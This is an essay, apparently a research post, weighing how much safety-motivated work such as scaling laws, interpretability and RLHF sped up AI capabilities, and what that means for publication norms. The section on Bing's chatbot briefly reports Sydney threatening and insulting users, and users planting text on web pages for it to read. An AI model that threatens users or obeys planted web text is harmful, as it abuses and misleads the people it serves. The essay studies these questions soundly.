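The most consequential training science study by people worried about safety is probably the scaling laws paper that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and seven colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. Some of their curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. According to their formula, ten times as much compute, allocated optimally, lowers the error by about 11%.

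The paper gives no safety motive, and the evidence for one comes mostly from later statements. In a conversation that Anthropic published in December 2024, the company's founders, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, recalled that the work came out of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. They had hoped that forecasting AI progress would get people to take safety seriously. Amodei also recalled wanting larger models because the existing ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. The founders were recalling events from almost five years earlier, and Anthropic's reputation depends partly on their concern for safety. Safety seems to have been one motive among several.

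Anthropic's founders are more direct about the effect on capabilities. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the scaling results were part of the justification for training GPT-3, and that the same team led that effort. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. A lab has much less reason to fear spending money on a large training run if it can predict the results.

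The paper's effect on investment is harder to establish. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, six months before publication, although early results may have circulated inside OpenAI by then. The idea wasn't entirely new, since Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had reported similar curves for language, images and speech in 2017. But Baidu didn't go on to build a model like GPT-3. The OpenAI team extended the curves much further, turned them into a rule for allocating a compute budget, and worked at a company willing to act on the results.

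The paper's rule for splitting a budget between model size and data was also wrong, as Chinchilla showed two years later, so it may have encouraged labs to spend more but less efficiently. But if the paper brought forward the growth in spending by even a month, its effect was hundreds of times the 1.3 hours a year that the headcount formula gives for 30 researchers.

This case counts against Christiano's general expectation, which covers all safety research, including research inside labs, because it shows that safety-motivated work can have a large effect on capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about small outside groups. Only ten people wrote the paper, but they had OpenAI's compute and could help decide what the company built next. A group like Timaeus has neither advantage, though it could publish a result that persuades a lab to spend its own money, and the scaling laws show how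 valuable such a result can be.

### Findings from small groups

The clearest test of the claim about small groups would be to look for one of their findings in a published recipe for a large model. An obvious candidate is grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly starts to get new examples right. Researchers at OpenAI described the effect in small networks that were learning arithmetic. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the induction heads paper, later analyzed one such network and showed how it did the arithmetic.

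Someone could conceivably use the grokking work to make large models generalise sooner, which would reduce the cost of training. Nanda thought that unlikely, and *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* reports his view that it would be surprising if the work were directly useful for capabilities. The closest known connection to capabilities is Hyena. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes Hyena's developers as writing that their work "would not have been possible without" research on how transformers work, including Nanda's. But they relied most on the recall puzzle, and nothing in Hyena's design depends on delayed generalisation.

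Singular learning theory, the mathematical framework that Timaeus applies to training, has had even less visible influence. No major developer is known to have credited it in a published training recipe. The Kimi Linear report, for example, justifies its design with recall puzzles, hardware speed and experiments in which the team removed one component at a time.

EleutherAI's work is different because other researchers have used it widely. H3, Hyena and the models in *Zoology* were all trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's large text dataset. *Zoology* also used EleutherAI's training software, and Gu and Dao compared Mamba with its Pythia models. These are tools and data rather than findings about how training works, but they made it cheaper for university groups to develop and test new architectures.

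EleutherAI also helped to spread at least one method, rotary position embeddings, which represent the order of words. Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced them in 2021. EleutherAI adopted them early, and in 2023 Meta named EleutherAI's GPT-Neo project as the inspiration for using them in its first LLaMA model. People from EleutherAI and another small group, Nous Research, later helped to develop YaRN, which adapts these embeddings to longer texts. DeepSeek used YaRN in its V3 model. Moonshot has since dropped rotary embeddings altogether from Kimi K3.

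A small group's work can therefore end up in large developers' training recipes. These examples are weaker evidence about safety research itself, because EleutherAI also exists to make AI research more open, and extending a model's context window is ordinary capabilities work.

Tilde is similarly hard to classify. Lists of AI safety organisations include it as an interpretability group, but it also publishes research on optimizers, including a 2025 variant of Muon. People who research optimizers are trying to make training work better, so the discount for having another aim shouldn't apply to them. For such a group, e in the headcount formula could be close to 1 instead of 0.1.

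### Why the record is hard to read

If a lab that keeps its methods secret had used a result from Timaeus to choose its training data, outsiders would probably not know. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* also describes how interpretability could help without leaving a trace in the finished model. Tools that show whether a network has learned a concept could let engineers test changes faster, and a lab could benefit from them without mentioning them in a paper.

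Citations are an unreliable guide to a study's influence, even where companies publish. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with introducing the associative recall task, although Fu and colleagues had traced it to 2016. Anyone counting citations would therefore credit the safety researchers with an older idea. Researchers also cite well-known papers to explain why a problem matters, whether or not those papers changed what they did. Citations can also understate influence, because ideas spread when people talk or change jobs.

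The small number of cases is a more basic limitation. Suppose safety-motivated researchers had published 300 papers on training and interpretability, and none had led to a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. If each paper had a 1% chance of producing such a gain, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so this record would only just rule out a 1% chance per paper. That chance is enough for a group publishing 30 papers a year to bring AI forward by 19 days annually. Confirming that the chance is no higher than 1 in 35,000, the figure that matches the headcount estimate, would take around 105,000 papers with no such gain.

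The chance of success may also change as the research improves. One researcher consulted for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought that good alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. People who understood networks that well could probably also build far more efficient ones, but no published study comes close to that level of understanding.

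## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the most disputed case

Research on RLHF develops a way to train models rather than explaining how they learn, so it isn't training science. It is still a useful comparison because Christiano and one of his critics each estimated how much it sped up AI and argued in public over the steps in those estimates.

### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered demonstrating the idea with simulated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project trained simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games.

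An early attempt to use RLHF on language models, also in 2017, didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to work on language models, and the team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which grew into a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

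Lowe's team described its method in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3 and trained it further in three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate the answers in this collection. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer.
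3. The model answers another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts it to get high scores.

In the third step, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model from step 1. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from the supervised version, where the reward model's scores become unreliable. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

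The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. For the largest version, the RLHF run used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The contractors judged how well a model did what they asked, which is only part of what it can do, so their ratings don't establish a hundredfold compute-equivalent gain. Such a gain would be worth two years of progress at tenfold yearly growth. RLHF initially made the models worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, and Ouyang's team had to mix in some of the original training to recover most of the loss. RLHF therefore affected the pace of AI mainly by making models more useful, which attracts customers and investment.

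### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano's guess that he sped up AI by a few days comes from a footnote he added long after writing his post. He also guessed there that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top 10. He put the speed-up at a few tenths of a percent during that time, which is consistent with a few days, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

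Christiano's guess of 0.3% is far more than an equal share of the field. For an equal share to be that large, the field would have needed to have about 330 people, with no duplicated work. If it had 3,000, the headcount formula with λ at one half gives an average researcher 0.017%, so Christiano's guess makes him about 18 times as influential as the average researcher. With the formula's discount for people who have another aim, the ratio is 180. Christiano's general argument starts from the small number of safety researchers, but his estimate for himself shows that a headcount can be badly misleading about one person's influence.

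Christiano's case is a poor guide to a typical safety researcher's effect on capabilities, though. People discuss his effect because RLHF succeeded, and he had OpenAI's compute, as the scaling laws team did. His figure also includes more than RLHF. In the comments on his post, he wrote that the better argument against the safety community's record is that its members helped to train large language models.

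### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Christiano published the post, thought the effect was much larger. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

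Habryka also doubted that others would soon have done the same. He wrote that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF process except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He overlooked DeepMind, which described an RLHF-trained chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. But Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow is weak evidence that people with no connection to Christiano's team would have developed the method.

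Habryka remembered people working on RLHF assuring him that it wouldn't remove an obstacle to commercial products, because if it did, companies would already be working on it. He thought Christiano had made this argument too, but wasn't certain. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that others would have done so once it mattered commercially. Researchers in training science could make the same argument about their own work, but companies can overlook something valuable for years, as they did with the main ingredient of Muon.

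At first Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. It turned out that Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally, and put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. Another commenter thought this much too high. Measured against Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. The two then converted it into time:

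| Cause | Whose estimate | AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more investment for one year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2–5% more total investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into advanced AI than most AI investment does. He guessed that each dollar would therefore speed up advanced AI three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

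Christiano's conversion looks reasonable. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lasting 2–5% increase in compute equals three to eight days of growth. The $10 billion figure is much less certain, because nobody knows what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

Christiano suggested asking how much earlier the investment came because of ChatGPT. If spending doubles every year, an extra 2–5% raises it to a level companies would have reached anyway 10 to 26 days later. Time is the better measure here because the boom was still accelerating. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. A one-off $10 billion added by ChatGPT in 2023 would be trivial by comparison, but if ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by a month, the extra spending has been many times larger.

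### Publicity now or later

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by at most 15 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks would then require AI progress to have moved forward by more than half as much as the excitement did, and at the top of the range by more than the excitement did. But GPT-4 might have attracted less attention without ChatGPT's interface and existing users.

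On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Christiano guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, though less clearly harmful than a general acceleration of AI. ChatGPT also got governments to start preparing. He thought that without it, a similar shock would probably have come with GPT-4 or its successor, leaving less time before dangerous AI.

He also expected faster progress later to cancel part of any delay, because good research ideas would still be available and companies that had underestimated AI would rush to catch up. He guessed that this would cancel half to two-thirds of a one-year slowdown in 2023. Applying the same fractions to his estimate of 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT leaves about two days to two weeks.

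Habryka worried most that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race, an effect that none of these figures measures. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the heads of the AI labs, and thought that regulation would be harder to pass once both companies had committed to the race. Another commenter expected large companies to welcome regulation that smaller rivals could hardly afford to comply with.

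### Whether the effects must add up

Christiano also objected that the $10 billion gave ChatGPT too much credit. Many other things influenced AI investment in 2023, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's early reluctance to scale up its language models and the surprising success of transformers. If each received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

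In response, Habryka guessed that investment could vary by about 50% with market conditions and the success of products, and that products accounted for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. His $10 billion for ChatGPT was then 8–20% of the amount he attributed to all products, which he found plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano later corrected his own objection, because independent causes combine by adding their variances rather than their effects. Suppose the standard deviation of investment is $100 billion. Its variance is then 100², or 10,000 in squared billions of dollars. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would produce the same variance, since 100 × 10² is also 10,000. The hundred effects total $1 trillion if one ignores their direction, but in practice most of them cancel out.

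Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole even when nothing is random. If two people start a company that neither would have started alone, each person's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so their effects add up to 200% of it. The effects can also add up to less than the whole. If RLHF and supervised fine-tuning would each have produced a successful chatbot, taking away either one would have changed very little, but taking away both would have left OpenAI with a model that was hard to use.

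This also makes it risky to estimate the effect of all safety research by adding up estimates for single papers. If two papers could replace each other, the field might have progressed almost as fast if one had been missing, but noticeably more slowly if both had been.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He thought it succeeded mostly because its chat interface was easy to access and because people had noticed little of the progress since GPT-3. Habryka thought good examples would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said.

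Two models that OpenAI offered to developers come close to a direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, partly on model answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. A commenter who worked with the models most days noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was obviously better. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, and 002 had already learned from human ratings.

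Ouyang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, since both models came from GPT-3. Contractors preferred the RLHF model's answers to the supervised model's about 73% of the time, which is more than a modest difference, at least in how much people like the answers.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) later fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, using supervised learning and no reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as equal to or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, and GPT-4's in 43%. LIMA and OpenAI's models had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. But it does suggest that a team with a strong model could have built a likeable assistant without RLHF.

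However, people's preferences are an imperfect measure of ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 maths problems. The first got many of the test problems wrong, but its answers were still preferred more often. Style may therefore explain part of both LIMA's 65% and InstructGPT's 73%. This hardly matters for explaining ChatGPT's popularity, since a pleasant style helps a chatbot win users.

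John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, discussed the question on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024. He thought one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating text it couldn't have written itself. He said several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", but the work would have been "non-trivial". He knew the project better than anyone else in the debate, and his answer is nearer to Christiano's position than to Habryka's. Without RLHF, OpenAI would probably have had a somewhat worse chatbot, or the same one some months later.

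### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for threatening and insulting users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable, and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

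Other commenters thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't do even though neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney also read web pages before answering, and some users planted text for it to find.

Schulman recalled that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, like Sydney, sometimes gave unhinged answers, even though they had gone through the company's full process for instruction-following models, which included reinforcement learning. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4. Sydney's behaviour may therefore have come from an early version of a powerful new model, whether or not Microsoft used RLHF.

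One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its bad answers. LIMA's results give this some support. The model responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts, which would worry any large company, though its training included just 13 safety examples. If the commenter is right, average ratings understate how much RLHF helped companies release chatbots.

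### Whether Schulman's team would have done it anyway

Christiano argued that others would have built something like ChatGPT, and his best example was Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, had helped to invent PPO, and turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano expected that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

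Schulman's recollections mostly support Christiano. He confirmed that GPT-3 changed his team's direction. The team had built a system that answered questions by searching the web, and they realized that users would want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to be conversational. Google had already published work on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, though Schulman saw them more as entertainment than as practical tools. None of this depended on Christiano's team having developed RLHF first, although Schulman's team did benefit from it.

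When Schulman left for Anthropic in 2024, he said one reason was that he wanted to focus on alignment. This fits Habryka's view of Schulman's motives, but it doesn't show that Schulman would have given up a promising project several years earlier.

Schulman nevertheless said in a later interview, summarised in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the field overlooked the necessary steps for about three years. Christiano is confident that someone would have developed RLHF when it mattered, but that leaves open how long it would have taken.

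### Reinforcement learning since 2024

Christiano and Habryka had this argument before reinforcement learning became central to the most capable models. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods that labs use after a model's initial training: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Labs have used RLVR to train models to reason at length before they answer.

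OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. For 18 months, the company's gains came from further training, as it put more and more compute into reinforcement learning. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks the kind of long reasoning that RLVR teaches has probably sped up AI progress in general. Part of the gain comes from the extra compute that such models use to answer each question, and Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* that this compute accounts for most of the gain.

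Developers still use supervised fine-tuning, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes as a necessary foundation for the best results. They also have simpler ways to use human preferences than ordinary RLHF. One of these, DPO, learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, and *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this avoids generating new answers during training. Ordinary RLHF is therefore easier to replace now than in 2022, even though reinforcement learning as a whole has become more necessary.

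If RLHF contributed to RLVR, that could matter more than its effect on ChatGPT. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that an index of the best models' capabilities has risen about twice as fast since reasoning models appeared in 2024. If earlier work on RLHF brought this change forward by one month, AI would have made an extra month's worth of progress at the old pace during that month. That much progress takes two weeks at the new pace, so every later capability would arrive two weeks sooner for as long as the faster pace lasted. This speedup is several times what Christiano estimated for his own work.

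There are reasons to doubt that RLHF brought RLVR forward by much. RLVR needs neither human ratings nor a model of them, and PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's history is also hard to reconcile with a close connection between the two methods. The company used RLHF from its early days, but nostalgebraist found that its models began to improve faster only in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, whereas nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. If so, several years of experience with RLHF didn't get Anthropic to this more important method before late 2025.

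## Whether a small effect settles what a researcher should do

Suppose the headcount estimate is right, and 30 safety-motivated researchers who study training bring advanced AI forward by 1.3 hours a year. Concluding from this that they can publish whatever they like requires assuming that effects this small don't matter morally. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this kind of assumption is a mistake.

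### Small effects on very many people

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists five mistakes in moral arithmetic, one of which is treating a very small chance as no chance. In his example, a voter in a large, closely contested state has perhaps a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, but the result affects 200 million Americans. Voting is therefore worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. Parfit also imagines nuclear engineers who ignore every risk of one in a million. Because a reactor has many parts and each carries such a risk every day, a catastrophe would come fairly soon.

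The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the chance of advanced AI killing everyone rises by one percentage point for each year sooner it arrives. Then 1.3 hours adds about 1.5 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 12,000 deaths, or 400 for each of the 30 researchers. The expected number is large because so many people are at risk, even though the 1.3 hours will almost certainly make no difference. They matter only if something important depends on them, such as a safety technique that a lab finishes just too late.

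High stakes magnify the benefits of the research too. If the same year's work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million, it saves twice as many lives in expectation as it costs. Parfit's argument therefore doesn't show that the researchers should stop. It shows that they can't defend their work only by pointing out how little it does for capabilities, and have to estimate what it does for safety. (Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases might even count the 1.3 hours as a benefit.)

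Parfit's most disputed claim is about effects that nobody could notice. He imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty, wounded men. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to feel, yet Parfit thinks each person clearly ought to pour. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted this conclusion but found Parfit's main arguments for it highly questionable, including the claim that pain can ease by an amount too small to notice. The argument about AI doesn't depend on that claim, because everyone would notice a catastrophe. Only its probability is small, and Parfit thought it implausible to treat a very small chance as no chance at all.

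### What one group can change, and what a norm can

In 1984 Parfit also held that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. He soon changed his mind. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), a rough draft, argues that the effects of single acts are enough to explain all such cases.

This matters for research because several groups can make the same discovery. If the water cart is already full, another pint runs down a drain, and nobody has a reason to add one. Similarly, if five groups are about to publish the same finding, one group's silence delays it very little, although silence from all five might delay it by a year. On Parfit's later view, each group should stay silent if doing so has no downside, in case the others do the same. If silence does have a downside, a group that stays silent alone makes things slightly worse, so it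 first has to judge what the others will do. A shared norm about publication makes that easier to predict.

The commenter who guessed in 2023 that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10% thought this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. The commenter gave no evidence for the 10%, which would be a very large effect for a publishing norm. Withholding publications can't slow AI progress by more than publishing them would have sped it up. With the same 10,000 lab researchers and λ at one half, the work of all 604 technical safety researchers would make progress 10% faster only if each contributed about three and a half times as much to capabilities as a lab researcher does. According to another comment in the discussion, the burden of proof is on those who want caution, because the record so far doesn't show that interpretability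 is especially useful for capabilities.

A norm might still have a large effect if it stopped one exceptional finding, or if the labs adopted it for their own research. Even then, the 10% would have to be weighed against the norm's effect on interpretability. The reader who disagreed with the commenter accepted that publishing norms could substantially affect capabilities, but expected them to substantially affect interpretability too, and thought the proposed norms would increase the risk on balance.

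### Comparing the gain to each field

Some people defend publication on the grounds that safety research is a much smaller field than capabilities research, so the same finding advances it proportionally more. Suppose a paper answers a question that each field would otherwise have spent 20 researcher-years on. With 604 researchers, the safety field saves 20/604 of a year, or 12 days. With 10,000, the capabilities field saves 20/10,000 of a year, or about 18 hours. For the two gains to be equal, the paper would have to save capabilities researchers about 17 times as much work as it saved safety researchers.

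But many findings save more work when more people use them. A faster way to train experimental models helps everyone who trains them, and in this example the labs have 17 times as many people who could use it. If it makes every researcher 2% more productive, both fields gain about a week per year, and the safety field no longer gains more by being smaller.

| What the finding does | Safety gains in the first year | Capabilities gains in the first year |
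|---|---|---|
| Saves each field 20 researcher-years | 12 days | 18 hours |
| Makes every researcher 2% more productive | 7 days | 7 days |
| The same, but safety researchers need six months to start using it | 4 days | 7 days |

The last row illustrates the objection, raised in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, that capabilities researchers exploit a shared finding faster than safety researchers do. James Payor, one of the commenters, thought that improving a network is easier than understanding it, and that far more people have an incentive to improve one. An engineer can also see within days whether a change lowers a model's error, while a safety researcher may have no comparable score. Payor described a repeated pattern in which researchers understand networks a little better, someone uses the insight to build a larger or more complicated network,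 and nobody understands the new one. Even when both fields gain equally, anything that doesn't speed up, such as legislation, has less time.

People who excuse a finding's effect on capabilities because someone else would soon have made the same finding should also discount its benefit to safety, though perhaps by a different amount. Far more people are looking for ways to make training cheaper than for ways to detect deception, so a result that helps with both might have reached the labs soon anyway but safety researchers much later.

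It is therefore unhelpful to sort research into safe and dangerous kinds. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends asking how much a technique accelerates AI for each unit of benefit to alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. By that standard it criticizes RLHF, which it says helps a lot with the alignment that companies need to sell a product but much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* uses a simple model to set a limit on how much general AI knowledge a safety project can produce, per unit of safety knowledge, and still do more good than harm.

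A high enough ratio of safety benefit to capabilities benefit could even justify advancing capabilities on purpose. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes to measure and improve how well language models reason about subjects like philosophy, where nobody can check answers against a known truth. The hope is that this ability would help safety research more than it helps capabilities research.

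### Bushnaq's dilemma

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, doubts that anyone can get much of the safety benefit without also improving capabilities. He thinks good alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He sees little sign that present networks, which people found mostly by poorly informed guesswork, are close to the best the available hardware and data allow, so people who understood networks that well would probably find large improvements. He thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities so far largely because it is still very bad.

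This creates a dilemma for anyone who defends training science as harmless. Work too weak to accelerate AI may also be too weak to make it safe, and if the work becomes strong enough to do that, it will probably accelerate AI too. A commenter on the same post compares the situation to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for nuclear bombs and reactors.

The dilemma is a good argument against the defence but a weaker one against the research. If the benefits to safety and capabilities always rise together, their ratio stays the same, and a strong result could be as worthwhile as a weak one, or more so because more is at stake. But the two do not always rise together. Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, pointed out that many techniques that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Examples include training a network to keep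 concepts separate and forcing it to work in distinct modules.

Neel Nanda, who analysed grokking, agrees with Bushnaq that real success in interpretability would help both safety and capabilities, and that the two effects are closely correlated. He still wants a large, open field. He argues that researchers should plan for success, because if they stay this bad at interpretability they should give up and do something else. He considers good interpretability far better on balance than most capabilities work. He thinks the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, since someone whose results would do harm if published should probably have worked on something else. He also thinks a better understanding of a few central questions, such as how networks store more concepts than they have neurons, is well worth its effect on capabilities.

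Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI risk, draws a different conclusion from much the same premises. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guesses that interpretability research is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy now would hinder the field's growth. But he expects a successful field to find serious capabilities improvements before it learns enough to prevent a disaster. He therefore thinks interpretability researchers should start working in private before they reach that point, and share results within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He considers it much more urgent for openly published capabilities research to become private than for interpretability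 research to do so.

Part of the disagreement may be about how hard alignment is. Thomas Kwa, who worked with Soares at MIRI, explained this with a graph of capabilities against alignment progress in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). If alignment is fairly easy, a research programme that advances both quickly can solve it before anyone builds dangerous AI. If alignment is very hard, the same programme leads to dangerous AI before alignment is solved, and a slower programme with a better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress would have been the right choice.

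Soares's plan also requires researchers to notice when their work is becoming dangerous. Kwa thought this feasible, because a group is unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once and can go private when its results start to look impressive. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post was more pessimistic, suggesting that people often learn what an insight is good for only years after it is published. The induction heads paper is some evidence for this, since its most direct use in capabilities work came nine months later, from another team designing a different kind of network.

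### What secrecy costs

In 2018, MIRI began keeping most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Kwa's team of junior researchers worked there from September 2022, with Soares as an occasional mentor, and studied idealised forms of reasoning and planning. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were close to capabilities insights. The researchers could share their own ideas but needed his approval to share his. Since they were trying to learn his way of thinking, they often couldn't tell which ideas were his and which were theirs. Kwa recalled that this discouraged them from sharing anything.

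A year later, Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (protecting sensitive information). The worry was that Soares's way of thinking would spread from the team to other safety researchers and then to OpenAI, but Kwa didn't think they had enough evidence for this. When the team finally discussed its work with an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

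His colleague Jeremy Gillen thought the secrecy was basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. The project had other problems too, including inexperience and a mentor who was available only one week in six. It is therefore weak evidence about how much harm secrecy did, and it has little bearing on training science, where researchers can test many of their ideas by experiment. But it does show how secrecy can delay the criticism that would end a failing project.

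Even a modest loss of this kind can outweigh the benefit of withholding. If 30 researchers become 10% less productive because they can't discuss their work freely, the safety field loses three researcher-years each year, which is about 1.8 days of work by the whole field. Under the headcount formula, withholding everything they produce would slow AI by at most 1.3 hours. But the formula describes an average year, and the comparison would reverse in a year when the group found something like Muon.

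Secrecy is especially harmful in a field that builds tools. A commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability software will improve as PyTorch did, through thousands of small contributions from its users. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant anyone could easily look inside a model. Six months is far more than any estimate of how much a small group would speed up capabilities, so the commenter is judging the value of widely used tools, and others could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

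Much of the harm from caution falls on newcomers. Hobbhahn and Chan describe people so afraid of causing harm with their first project that they hardly start. They and Nanda think such people should worry much less, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. Publications also help young researchers get jobs and help the field attract academics. One commenter, who had students at the University of Melbourne working on safety, pointed out that academics will publish something either way. Drawing them into interpretability would be progress even if they chose topics that also helped capabilities, because many now work on capabilities alone.

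*I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023) extends this into a general case against individual restraint. It argues that only people who worry about AI risk will withhold their work, which will slow AI very little but make safety research worse and more isolated from the people who build the models. The post also argues that alignment work that avoids all implications for capabilities is unlikely to produce useful results. In the comments, its author adds that fear makes people believe in uncertain harms and doubt equally uncertain benefits.

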